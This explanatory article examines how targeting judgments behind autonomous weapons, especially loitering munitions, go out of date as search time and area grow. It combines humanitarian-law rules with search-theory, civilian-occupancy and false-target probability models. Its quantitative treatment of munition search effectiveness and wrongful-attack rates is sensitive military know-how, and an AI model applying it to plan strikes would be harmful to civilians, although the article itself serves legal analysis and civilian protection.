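# How targeting judgments go out of date as time passes and the search area grows

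## What is a targeting judgment, and how can it go out of date?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. One kind is the loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches it with its own sensors and dives on an object that fits a stored description. Before anyone releases such a weapon, someone has to make a targeting judgment, which means assessing what it may strike in that area, whether those things are lawful targets, and what harm to civilians to expect. A soldier with a rifle makes this judgment and acts on it within seconds, but a loitering munition can strike hours after the judgment was made, when vehicles may have driven off, families come home or front lines shifted. States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention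 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and part of that debate is about how long, and over how large an area, a person's judgment can still account for what the weapon does.

### How the weapon finds a target

The definitions of an autonomous weapon in use are fairly similar, despite the long debate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds nearly the same definition in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons and in the June 2026 version of the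 rolling text, the draft that the chair of the CCW expert group has been revising since 2024. Borderline cases are less settled. The rolling text excludes a missile if the people carrying out the attack have already determined the specific target. The ICRC regards landmines set off by a victim as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas Sari thinks they only react and don't choose between candidates.

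All these weapons depend on a target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, gives examples from existing systems in *Target profiles* (2019): weight for many landmines, the shape of a heat source for certain anti-armour munitions, sound for some torpedoes, and a radar signature for some missile defences. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. As Sari describes it, the weapon flies into an area its users have defined, searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks when it finds a match, without a person confirming it.

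A profile only approximates what its designers had in mind. An anti-personnel mine that detonates under a weight of more than 10 kg will kill a soldier, but also a farmer or a goat. Article 36 makes the same point about a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander may want to hit enemy armour, but civilian vehicles also fit the profile, and the weapon cannot tell them apart.

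This way of working explains why users cannot say in advance what they will hit. An artillery crew fires at a particular place and time because a commander believes the target is there at that moment. The commander may be wrong, but has still chosen where the shell lands. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and a region to search, and what the weapon hits depends on what passes through that region. In a paper on how to structure regulation, Article 36 (2019) called this a "window of uncertainty" about the weapon's effects. The ICRC adds that the user will probably not know who or what else the strike will affect. This uncertainty exists even when the weapon works as intended. Armed forces want such weapons partly because they can attack things whose position nobody knows. The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that users can launch it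 without prior intelligence on the target's location.

Activation is the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. It can come after launch, since a munition might fly for half an hour before anyone switches on its search function. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, headquarters staff check and approve a target, and the operators who carry out the attack must then confirm, by eye or with sensors, that the object in front of them is the one headquarters approved. This step, called positive identification, catches many changes that have happened since the planning. Activation matters because nobody makes this check afterwards when a munition searches alone. As Sari puts it, a match with the profile counts as both validation and approval.

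### A six-hour search

Suppose a unit launches and activates a munition at 08:00 to search 20 square km for armoured vehicles for up to six hours. The area is equal to a square about 4.5 km on a side, which a car on a decent road can cross in about five minutes. It contains a village and a main road. The officer who approves the launch has drone pictures from 07:00 that show four enemy armoured vehicles in a wood near the northern edge, with no civilians close by.

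Existing machines can fly missions of six hours. Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the Harpy, says its missions can last up to nine hours. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the same figure for the Harpy NG, an advanced model. According to IAI, the Harop, a related weapon with an electro-optical seeker, can also spend nine hours searching a designated area for targets, including tanks. IAI calls the Harpy fully autonomous but does not use that phrase in its description of the Harop.

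The Mini Harpy is smaller, at 50 kg with a 7 kg warhead, and combines a radar-homing seeker with an optical and infrared one. IAI offers it with an operator in the loop, with full autonomy as an option. The company lists an operational range of 100 km and an endurance of at least 80 minutes. Janes, the defence publisher, reported an endurance of 120 minutes when IAI announced the weapon.

These are manufacturers' figures for flight, not for the size of the search area. Still, a circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,400 square km, more than 1,500 times the area in the example. No munition could search all of that in 80 minutes, but it could be sent to any part of it, so the user largely decides the boundary of the search for weapons of this class.

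### What the officer has to get right

The decision to launch at 08:00 is based on the beliefs that there are targets in the area, that they are lawful to attack, and that the harm to civilians will be acceptable. Each belief can become false while the others stay true.

An outdated judgment about presence can lead to a strike on a civilian object. If the four armoured vehicles leave at 09:30 and nothing else in the area fits the profile, the munition finds nothing and the attack fails. But suppose that two civilian excavators also fit the profile, and that the munition attacks the first match it meets, with an equal chance for each. While all four armoured vehicles are in the area, the chance that it hits one of them is four in six. After three have left, it is one in three. Once the last has gone, any strike will hit an excavator. Article 36 notes that, for weapons that strike only once,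 the chance of hitting a military vehicle, and so of gaining any military advantage, can depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around.

Whether an object is a lawful target can change without anything moving, and how easily it changes depends on the kind of object. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, meaning they are military in themselves. Other objects become targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it serves that use. The armoured vehicles in the earlier example are military by nature, so their status is fairly stable. Even so, by noon the crew of one vehicle may have climbed out to surrender, or the enemy may have marked another with a red cross and begun to move wounded soldiers in it,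 with little change in either vehicle's heat or outline.

A judgment about the expected harm to civilians can also go out of date, even if the target has not changed. At 11:00 the armoured vehicles are still in the wood, still hostile and still a good match for the target profile, but a group of people fleeing along the main road has stopped to rest under the same trees. The profile describes only the target, not its surroundings. Designers could in principle add profiles of things to avoid, such as ambulances, as some participants in the international discussions have suggested. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because the weapon would protect only those that its sensors could recognise.

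Whether civilian harm is "acceptable" also depends on the military gain from the strike, which can shrink over time. If four armoured vehicles block an advance at 08:00 but the advance has taken another route by 13:00, destroying them gains the attacker less. The strike would then be harder to justify, even if the expected number of casualties still matched the officer's prediction.

### The rules that the judgment serves

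International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, has three rules that bear on these beliefs. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of that last phrase, an object's status can change over time. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed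 at a specific military objective. An attacker relies on the beliefs about both presence and lawfulness to comply with distinction.

Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. The central issue in a long search is therefore the quality of the attacker's forecast of civilian harm and military advantage.

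Article 57 covers precautions, the effort an attacker must put into the judgment. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). They must also choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would be disproportionate. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to call off or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It is hard to see how either could become apparent to an attacker who has stopped looking, and much of the later legal argument depends on this provision.

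Verification has to come before the proportionality assessment because, as Sari points out, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. An officer who is mistaken about what the munition will strike has therefore also weighed the civilian harm against the wrong military gain.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to do all this. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must fulfil these obligations, and that a machine can carry out technical tasks but cannot determine whether an attack is lawful. Jensen reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without saying who must perform it, and expects that weapons may one day do it as well as people or better. The dispute has little practical effect for the munition in the example. It matches a heat pattern and does not weigh civilian harm, so unless someone keeps watching, the officer's assessment is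 the only one.

### Three variables

A targeting judgment goes out of date when it is correct at the time the weapon is activated but no longer fits the situation when the weapon strikes. This differs from a judgment that was wrong from the start because of poor intelligence or a careless reading of the pictures. The likelihood of a judgment going out of date depends on three variables, which the ICRC also names when it warns that changes in the environment may invalidate a judgment.

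Elapsed time is the time between the collection of the information behind the judgment and the strike. It is longer than the loiter time, which is how long the weapon searches the area. In the example, a strike at 13:00 comes five hours into the search but six hours after the drone pictures were taken. If the officer had relied on pictures from the previous evening, most of the elapsed time would have passed before launch, and a short loiter time would have done little to keep the judgment up to date.

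Dynamism is how fast targets, civilians and the military situation in the area change. The more dynamic the area, the less time it takes for a sound judgment to become unreliable. Six hours may change nothing important in an empty stretch of desert, but twenty minutes beside a school at the end of lessons can invalidate the whole assessment of civilian harm. Parts of a judgment about the same place can also go out of date at different speeds. Armoured vehicles may stay under trees all day, for example, while traffic on the main road changes by the minute.

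The search area is the ground or sea within which the weapon may select and strike targets. Enlarging it makes the targeting judgment less specific from the start, before any time has passed. An officer who orders a strike at 08:00 on one vehicle at a known crossroads can look at the houses around it and estimate who is inside. An officer who at the same time authorises strikes on armoured vehicles anywhere in 20 square km has to consider the wood, the village, the main road and everywhere between them, and will usually have less detailed information about each place. At 08:01 the second judgment is as recent as the first, but it includes no estimate for the spot where the munition will dive. Newer pictures of the wood would not help the officer estimate who is in the village.

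## How does elapsed time change what is known about targets and civilians?

In the six-hour search example, the information behind a strike will be between one and seven hours old. How much of it is still accurate depends on how fast vehicles and people move. A few simple models illustrate how the information becomes less accurate over time. Their speeds and rates are round numbers, so the percentages would be different in any real place.

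### A target that drives away

Search theory is a branch of operations research that grew out of the hunt for submarines in the Second World War. One of its standard problems starts with a target that someone sees for a moment and then loses. If the target's top speed is v, then after time t it can be anywhere in a circle of radius vt around the point where it was last seen. The area of that circle is πv²t². Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, calls the circle the "area of presence". Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, calls it the "farthest-on circle".

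A vehicle that can drive at 40 km/h could be anywhere within a circle of about 140 square km after 10 minutes and about 5,000 square km after an hour. The circle's area grows with the square of time, so waiting twice as long makes it four times larger. In the example, the munition begins to search after an hour, and the 20 square km it searches are only 0.4% of the area the armoured vehicles could have reached.

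The circle is an outer limit, and the target is not equally likely to be at every point inside it, because it may have stayed where it was, moved slowly or turned back. Morse therefore assumes that the probability is highest at the original point and falls to zero at the edge. Under this assumption, the chance that the target is within a fraction w of the circle's radius is 2w² − w⁴. For example, the target has a 44% chance of being within half the radius, an area that makes up a quarter of the circle.

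Terrain also shrinks the circle. Morse notes that a shoreline can close off some directions, and that a target with a preferred direction would produce something more like an expanding ellipse. Roads restrict the search area further. *Pursuit of a Moving Ground Target on a Graph Using Partial Information* (Kalyanam and Pachter, 2017) studies a vehicle that drives only on a known road network and has a minimum and a maximum speed. On a single straight road, a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h must be somewhere on a stretch of about 13 km after 10 minutes. If it also never drives slower than 20 km/h and never turns round, it must be on one of two stretches of 3.3 km, one in each direction. The length of road to search then grows in proportion to time, not its square. But every junction adds branches, and in a town with a dense grid of streets the vehicle could still reach almost two thirds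 of the circle.

The longer a weapon takes to reach a moving target's last known position, the larger the area it has to search, and that area keeps growing during the search. Marzolf, a US Air Force officer, calculated this growth in the early 2000s for the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition then in development. The air force wanted to use it against mobile missile launchers, which could leave a firing site within five minutes of a launch. LOCAAS would fly to the site, scan the ground with a laser sensor and attack an object that matched its stored templates. If a launcher fled at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), the search area would be 35 square miles after 10 minutes, 79 after 15 and 140 after 20. One LOCAAS could cover only about 25 square miles in its 15 minutes of searching.

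Morse explains why a longer search cannot make up for a late start. The area a weapon has searched grows in proportion to time, while the circle that could contain the target grows with the square of time. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the share searched peaks when the search has lasted as long as the initial delay. With Marzolf's figures, the peak is 12% for a delay of 10 minutes and about 6% for a delay of 20 minutes. Washburn tested a more generous formula, which adds up the searcher's chances of meeting the target from minute to minute. For a delay of 10 minutes, it gives a 38% chance of finding the launcher, even if the search never ends.

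Washburn tested that formula by having officer-students at the US Naval Postgraduate School chase each other on a screen. The pursuer had to wait before setting off, and the evader could not see the pursuer. The results fitted the formula reasonably well in three of the four set-ups, but in the fourth the pursuers did worse than it predicted. One of these pursuers searched in spirals for several games without success before realising that the evader kept going back to the centre and staying there. An old sighting can therefore become accurate again if the target returns to where it was seen, but the attacker has no way of knowing that this has happened.

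The usual remedy is to keep watching the target. Marzolf describes a strike aircraft whose sensors scan a circle two nautical miles across, so its crew must know the target's position to within one nautical mile. A vehicle at 40 km/h covers that distance in less than three minutes. Marzolf proposes that a surveillance aircraft follow the vehicle and keep sending its position to the strike aircraft. A munition that searches alone gets no such updates, so its user can either accept a falling chance of finding the target or set a larger search area.

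### A target that stays for a while

The armoured vehicles in the example were standing in a wood, and vehicles under cover often stay there for hours, so the expanding circle overstates how far they are likely to have moved. A better model assumes that a target stays for a random time with average T and is equally likely to leave in any minute while it is still there. The chance that it leaves during a short interval is then the interval's length divided by T. The chance that it is still there at time t is the product of its chances of staying through each interval up to then, which is e^(−t/T).

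Search theorists use the same curve for detection. *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics* (Rice, 2022) quotes the formula from a 1946 report by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, one of the founders of the field. It gives the chance that a searcher who looks continuously will have found a target by time t, provided that conditions stay the same. The dwell-time model replaces detection with departure and also assumes that conditions stay the same.

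If the four armoured vehicles move as a unit and T is two hours, the chance that they are still in the wood is 78% half an hour after the pictures were taken. It falls to 61% by 08:00, when the munition begins its search, and to 5% by 13:00. About two fifths of the total drop from 100% occurs in the first hour, before activation. If the vehicles instead leave independently of one another, the chance that at least one is still there at 13:00 is 18%.

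The assumption that a target is equally likely to leave in any minute is convenient but often wrong. A missile launcher's crew has a strong reason to leave just after firing, and a tank without fuel may not move for days. Some units move on a schedule. If the vehicles always stay exactly two hours, and the drone photographed them at an unknown point in their stay, the chance that they are still there after 30 minutes is 75%, close to the first model's estimate. After two hours it is zero, whereas the first model still gives 37%. An officer who knew the enemy's habits could forecast this much better than either formula, but only until the enemy changed those habits.

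An attacker's knowledge can also improve with time. *Some Weapon System Survival Probability Models*, an early operations research paper, allows for both possibilities: a shot's chance of destroying its target can fall with time, because the target may have moved, or rise, because the attacker has located it better. Whether the chance rises or falls depends on whether anyone is still collecting information.

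### A spot that civilians enter and leave

Suppose the pictures from 07:00 show nobody on the ground beside the vehicles. When this spot is empty, people arrive at a rate of a = 0.1 per hour, so it stays empty for ten hours on average. They leave at a rate of d = 0.4 per hour, so a visit lasts 2.5 hours on average. In the long run, the spot is occupied for an average of 2.5 hours in every 12.5, a share of p = a/(a + d) = 20%.

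The chance that the spot is occupied starts at zero. It rises at a rate of a times the chance that the spot is empty, and falls at a rate of d times the chance that it is occupied. At first almost all the change is upward, because there is hardly ever anyone there to leave. As the chance approaches p, arrivals and departures balance. After time t, the chance is p(1 − e^(−(a+d)t)), which gives 1.6% after 10 minutes and 19% after six hours.

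| Time since the pictures | Ground a vehicle could reach at 40 km/h | Chance that a parked target is still there (T = 2 hours) | Chance that civilians are on a spot that was empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 square km | 92% | 1.6% |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 square km | 78% | 4.4% |
| 1 hour | 5,030 square km | 61% | 7.9% |
| 2 hours | 20,100 square km | 37% | 13% |
| 6 hours | 181,000 square km | 5% | 19% |

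The first column soon becomes unrealistic, since no army lets its vehicles roam over an area three quarters the size of Great Britain. The other two level off because a probability cannot fall below zero and, in this model, the civilian probability cannot rise above p.

To judge proportionality, the attacker also needs to know how many people would be there. If visitors always come in groups of ten, the expected number on the spot is 0.16 after 10 minutes and 1.9 after six hours. But the actual number when the munition arrives would be either zero or ten, and after six hours it would be ten about one time in five.

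### What is left when the pictures are old

Now suppose the drone's pictures had shown a family resting on the spot. At 07:10, ten minutes later, the chance that someone is there would be 94%, compared with 1.6% if the spot had been empty. Those chances would justify opposite decisions. By 13:00, six hours after the pictures, they would be 24% and 19%, both close to the long-run share of 20%, so what the drone saw would make little difference to the forecast.

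That share is a very simple version of what armed forces call the pattern of life, the normal rhythm of civilian activity in a place, which they learn by watching the place over time. The model's best forecast is a weighted average of the snapshot and the pattern. The weight on the snapshot is e^(−(a+d)t), which is 92% after 10 minutes, 61% after an hour and 5% after six hours, and the rest goes to the pattern.

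A judgment based on the pattern of life therefore stays accurate longer than one based on a snapshot. An officer who sees nobody in the wood at 07:00 and assumes it is empty will be nearly right for a few minutes, then increasingly wrong. If two weeks of watching have shown that people use the spot a fifth of the time, an officer who relies on that figure will be overcautious at 07:10 and about right at 13:00. For a search of several hours, the two weeks of watching are much more useful than the latest picture, as long as life in the area goes on as before.

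Civilians' locations also change with the time of day. Census figures usually miss this because they record where people live, so an attacker who relied on them could think an office district was nearly empty at noon. In *Uncovering temporal changes in Europe’s population density patterns*, Batista e Silva, Freire and colleagues (2020) combine official statistics with other sources to account for how densities change as people move about. Ning, Li and colleagues (2024), who make hourly estimates for the United States in *Estimating hourly neighborhood population using mobile phone data*, note that LandScan, a set of gridded population maps, has separate estimates for day and night.

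Phone records can give much finer detail. *A 24-hour population distribution dataset based on mobile phone data* provides hourly figures for the Helsinki area in squares of 250 m by 250 m, with different patterns for Monday to Thursday, for Saturday and for Sunday. It combines records from Finland's largest mobile operator with data on land cover, buildings and how people spend their time. The night figures were checked against the population register and the daytime figures against a register of workplaces. The 20 square km of the example would contain 320 such squares and need about 23,000 separate figures. An attacker will rarely have records of this quality for enemy territory, and even these figures are averages, so an officer could not tell from them whether a particular family was in a particular wood.

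A clock-based pattern still helps with a long search if the officer checks how many people are usually there at each hour when the munition might strike. Between 08:00 and 14:00, a market may open and close, and children may go to school and come home. The officer has to plan for the hour when the most people are usually there, or switch the search off before that hour. A pattern for 08:00 alone would go out of date almost as a snapshot does.

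### Why minutes mean little without a rate

These formulas all scale elapsed time by how fast the situation changes. The expanding circle multiplies it by a speed, as vt. The dwell-time model divides it by the average stay, as t/T, and the occupancy model multiplies it by the sum of the arrival and departure rates, as (a + d)t.

Suppose people come and go ten times as often, with a = 1 and d = 4 per hour, as they might beside a busy shop. The long-run share is still 20%, but the chance that an empty spot has become occupied reaches 11% after 10 minutes, rather than the 100 minutes it took in the wood. Information about the spot therefore goes out of date ten times as fast.

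How many people are in a place and how quickly they come and go are separate facts, and an attacker needs both to estimate how long a judgment will last. In an apartment block at night, people are almost certainly at home and few will go out before morning, so a picture from midnight could still be a good guide at 04:00. A crossroads may be empty most of the time but change completely within a minute.

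The same reasoning applies to the attacker's speed. Rice divides an attack into finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, assigning a weapon and engaging it, and asks whether all five steps can be finished while the target is available, for example between a terrorist's drive to a restaurant and his departure from it. If the steps take 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes on average, this window has to last about 12 minutes for an 80% chance of success. The dwell-time model can be used to make the window's length random instead of fixed. An attack with these average times that starts as soon as the target stops would then succeed 93% of the time if the target stays for two hours on average, but 44% of the time if the average stay is 10 minutes.

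### When the fighting changes the pattern

All of this assumes that the rates stay the same, and in war they often don't. An evacuation can empty a village in a morning. A shift in the front line can send villagers into a wood that nobody used before, and displaced families may settle in a school or a factory for months. Such events change p itself, so the pattern of life goes out of date however long the attacker spent observing it.

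In the occupancy model, suppose that shelling begins nearby at 10:00 and people start to take shelter under the trees. Arrivals rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per hour while departures stay at 0.4, so the long-run share rises from 20% to 60%. By 13:00, the true chance that the spot is occupied is 58%. An officer who relied on either the 07:00 picture, which showed the spot empty, or the old pattern would put it at about 20%. A single new picture from 12:45 would be a far better guide than two weeks of earlier observation. The pattern's advantage over a single picture lasts only while people keep arriving and leaving at the same rates.

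Phone data from Ukraine show a change of this kind on a large scale. In normal times, people's movements are regular and fairly predictable. Shibuya, Jones and Sekimoto (2024), in *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine*, used about nine million location records from some 140,000 phone users to track how these patterns changed in the first three months of 2022. They treated the place where each phone spent most nights in a given week as the user's home, then adjusted the results to match the population.

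Kyiv began to lose people about five weeks before the Russian invasion of 24 February. In the second week of the invasion, it lost 4.3 times as many as in those five weeks together. From the third week, more people were coming to the city again. Areas just south of Kyiv took in many people from the first week, and areas near the western border did so in the second and third. By early March, a pattern of life from January would therefore have overstated the number of people in Kyiv and understated it in the places they fled to. Understating the number is more dangerous for civilians, because an attacker would expect too little harm.

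The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone has left. Shibuya and colleagues found that in the north of the country, 19% of people from wealthier areas relocated more than 500 km, compared with 9% of people from poorer areas. They also note that not everyone can flee and that the most vulnerable are usually poor. A district that has lost most of its people may still have many elderly or poor residents, who may stay indoors where a drone cannot see them.

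In Afghanistan, the average change was much smaller. *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement* (Tai, Mehra and Blumenstock, 2022) analysed records of about ten million subscribers from 2013 to 2017, together with 3,354 deadly events. It compared how many people left a district after violence with how many left at other times, allowing for the season and other changes over time. About ten days after an event, the odds that someone present in the district that day was now in a different one peaked at 4.0% above normal. After 120 days they were still about 2% above normal.

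An increase of 4% in the odds is slight and on its own would hardly affect a six-hour search, but it is an average over very different events. One day after violence involving the Islamic State, the odds were 12.7% higher, compared with 1.9% after violence involving the Taliban, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Attacks that killed many people caused more displacement, as did attacks in places with recent fighting. Violence had little effect in provincial capitals, while people in outlying districts often left for the capital of their own province. The study counts only moves between districts, so it would miss a family that walked from its house to a wood two kilometres away, and such short moves may matter most for a loitering munition.

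Neither war study can therefore supply the values of a and d for an actual targeting decision. The Afghan and Ukrainian data are too coarse, covering districts by day or provinces by week. They give good evidence that fighting changes the baseline, but much weaker evidence of how fast it does so around a single target. The Helsinki data have the right scale, with hourly figures for small squares, but they describe a city at peace.

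Tai and colleagues also found that people began to leave about five days before the violence that the press reported. NATO forces and the Taliban often warned civilians before major operations, with leaflets or with letters delivered at night, and rumours or smaller clashes may have had the same effect. Surveys from other conflicts suggest that the mere presence of armed forces can make people flee. This is evidence against another convenient assumption, that civilians move independently of the targets. If armoured vehicles drive into a village, they may cause its people to leave by the same road on which the munition is searching for those vehicles.

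## What does a larger search area do to the judgment?

An officer who fears that the armoured vehicles have left the wood can enlarge the search area so that the munition might still find them. But this weakens the judgment from the moment of activation, however recent the pictures are. A larger area contains more objects that the munition could mistake for a target, and it includes places that have little in common. Analysts with a fixed amount of time also have less time to study each square kilometre.

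### More objects to mistake for a target

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, modeled such mistakes mathematically for small munitions that search a wide area on their own. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, defines a false target as something that could fool the recognition software, for example because it is similar in size and shape to a real target. The civilian excavators in the six-hour example are false targets.

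Suppose there are on average n false targets per square km, scattered at random, and the munition attacks each one it meets with probability q. As in the dwell-time model, we multiply the chances of no wrongful attack in many small patches of ground, which gives e^(−nqA) for the whole area A. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore 1 − e^(−nqA), if the munition doesn't meet a real target first.

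With one false target per 10 square km (n = 0.1) and a one in ten chance of attacking it (q = 0.1), the chance of attacking at least one false target is 18% for the 20 square km of the example and 92.5% for 259 square km (100 square miles). The recognition software is equally good in both cases, so an officer cannot judge how likely a mistake is from a test of the software alone.

In his worked examples, Jacques uses values of nq between 0.005 and 0.05 per square km, which would give chances of 10% to 63% over 20 square km. He chose these values as inputs to a model, and they were not measured on a real weapon. He also notes that earlier analyses found this rate to be the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed. Armed forces therefore have a military reason to keep it low, because a munition that dives on an excavator can't be used against a real target.

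### What real targets change

A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so if it hits a tank early in its search, it cannot hit an excavator later. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive the chance of a wrongful attack when real and false targets compete in this way. If there are m real targets per square km, also scattered at random, and the munition recognises each with probability r, the chance is

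nq/(nq + rm) × (1 − e^(−(nq + rm)A)).

The fraction is the false targets' share of all attacks, and the rest is the chance that the munition attacks anything at all. A slightly different formula applies when there is exactly one real target. With r = 0.8, a value that Jacques uses, and the same n and q as before, the chances of a wrongful attack are:

| Real targets in the area | 20 square km | 259 square km |
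|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 92.5% |
| One | 11% | 70% |
| Four on average | 6% | 45% |
| One per 5 square km throughout | 6% | 6% |

Enlarging the search area adds almost no risk if the enemy is as dense in the larger area as in the smaller one, because the munition will usually find a real target first. But if an officer enlarges the area because four armoured vehicles may have moved, the larger area includes more excavators and no more armoured vehicles, so the chance that the munition attacks an excavator rises from 6% to 45%. If the vehicles have left the larger area too, the chance is 92.5%.

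Searching far from a target's likely position can also make the weapon less useful. Kish and colleagues give an example with five false targets per square km, if their unit of distance is read as a km. The attacker has a rough position for one target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 km, and the munition spirals outwards from there to a radius of 5 km. To keep the chance of a wrongful attack at 20%, the user must make the sensor so strict that the munition attacks the real target only 5.7% of the time. With a radius of 1 km and a sensor that recognises the target half the time, the same formulas give a 41% chance of attacking the target and a 10% chance of a wrongful attack.

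Sending more munitions adds warheads, but the munitions may all make the same mistake. Jacques imagines an area where the software has a 5% chance of mistaking a false target for a real one for 60% of the false targets. The chance is 10% for another 10% of them and 20% for the remaining 30%, so q averages 10%. But if one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, that object is probably a confusing one, and a second munition has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake.

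This matters if two munitions have to agree before either attacks. If their mistakes were independent, the rule would cut q from 10% to 1%, but in this example q falls only to 1.45%. With no real targets present, the chance of a wrongful attack over 259 square km would then fall from 92.5% to 31%. The munitions would also miss more real targets, since both would have to recognise the same one.

### One judgment for unlike places

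False targets are rarely spread evenly. Jacques points out that the rate of false attacks depends on the terrain as well as the target. It would be much lower for a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one searching for a command van around a highway intersection. Kish and colleagues therefore let the density of false targets vary from place to place, so the formula uses the total number of false targets along the munition's path instead of n times A.

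Suppose that 18 of the 20 square km in the example are woods and fields, with 0.02 false targets per square km, and the other 2 are the village and the main road, with 0.82 per square km. The average is still 0.1, so the chance of a wrongful attack if there are no real targets remains 18%. The village and the road make up a tenth of the area but contain more than four fifths of the false targets. If the officer excludes the village and the road, the chance falls to about 4%. Searching 100 square km of woods and fields like these would carry the same 18% risk as searching the original 20 square km.

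When a search area includes different kinds of places, it is also harder to forecast the harm from a strike on a real target. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, gives an example in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. A munition loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles to look for enemy tanks. If it finds one in an open field where fighting is going on, civilians are unlikely to be nearby. If it finds the tank driving through a town, the harm could be much greater, and an operator who isn't watching may not know about it.

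This difference doesn't show up in an average, as with the groups of ten visitors in the wood. If nine strikes in ten would land in open country and kill no civilians, while the tenth would kill ten people in the town, the expected number of deaths per strike is one. Adding empty fields to the area would lower that average without making the town safer.

The ICRC holds that the user must make sure that every possible strike in the area would be lawful, so an acceptable average across the area would not be enough. The officer would have to assess the town separately or keep the weapon out of it. The military gain can also differ between places, since a tank blocking a bridge is worth more to the attacker than one broken down far from the fighting. Each kind of place the officer adds therefore needs its own comparison of harm and gain.

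### Less attention for each square km

Someone has to look at the ground to make those comparisons. *The Theory of Search* (1996), a U.S. Coast Guard guide for rescuers, measures how thoroughly a team has searched an area by coverage, which is search effort divided by the size of the area. Search effort is the width of the strip that a searcher can effectively sweep, multiplied by the distance travelled. If the searcher's path is random, the chance of finding an object in the area is 1 − e^(−coverage). If the search is perfectly orderly and the sensor is perfect, the chance equals the coverage, up to 100%. The guide treats these as the lower and upper bounds for an organised search.

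The guide is about searching for survivors from ships and aircraft, but the same reasoning gives a rough idea of how a larger area affects an analyst's chance of noticing people. Suppose an analyst has time to examine 20 square km of pictures carefully before activation. If the search area is 20 square km, coverage is 1, and the analyst has a 63% to 100% chance of noticing a group of people who are visible in the pictures. If the area is 259 square km, the chance is between 7% and 8%. Examining the larger area as closely would take 13 analysts.

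An analyst who knows the area can do better by spending most of the time on the village and the roads, where people are most likely to be, but could then miss a family that has fled into the wood.

Software can also help by speeding up the search. SpaceNews reported on a test in which a computer searched 90,000 square km for missile sites in less than an hour and matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts. People searching the same area without it took about 60 hours on average. However, missile sites are large and fixed, and many have a recognisable layout. People resting under trees are much harder to find in a satellite picture, especially an old one. Anyone who checks only the software's list of candidates will also miss whatever it leaves out. In the same test, all six people who worked from such a list missed one site that the software had dropped.

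### Trumbull's school buses

Trumbull's Lieber Institute article gives a second example, in which a munition correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. The danger depends on how many armoured vehicles and school buses are in the search area. Suppose the munition searches the 100 square miles of his first example, which contain four armoured vehicles and 40 school buses, and encounters them in random order. On average, it would mistake four buses for armoured vehicles, about as many as there are real ones. Despite the 99% figure, the chance that its only attack hits a bus is about 47%.

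Trumbull suggests launching the munition at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. The operator could also find out where the schools are and program the weapon not to fly within 500 feet (about 150 m) of them, because school buses usually park there overnight. In towns, a smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a real target.

These measures would barely shrink the search area. If there are 20 schools, the exclusion zones would cover about 1.5 square km, or 0.6% of the area. If 36 of the 40 buses are inside them, the chance of hitting a bus falls from 47% to about 8%, and any bus hit would probably be empty. Cutting the area in half at random would lower that chance much less, because it would remove about half of the armoured vehicles along with half of the buses.

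But the remedies assume that the operator knows where the buses are and when people use them. In a war, a bus may carry evacuees at night, or park somewhere else because the school is full of displaced families. If the armoured vehicles have left, the four buses outside the zones still create a 34% chance of a wrongful attack. The remedies also work only for weaknesses that testing has revealed. A munition that confuses armoured vehicles with harvesters would need different exclusion zones, and nobody would draw them without knowing about that confusion.

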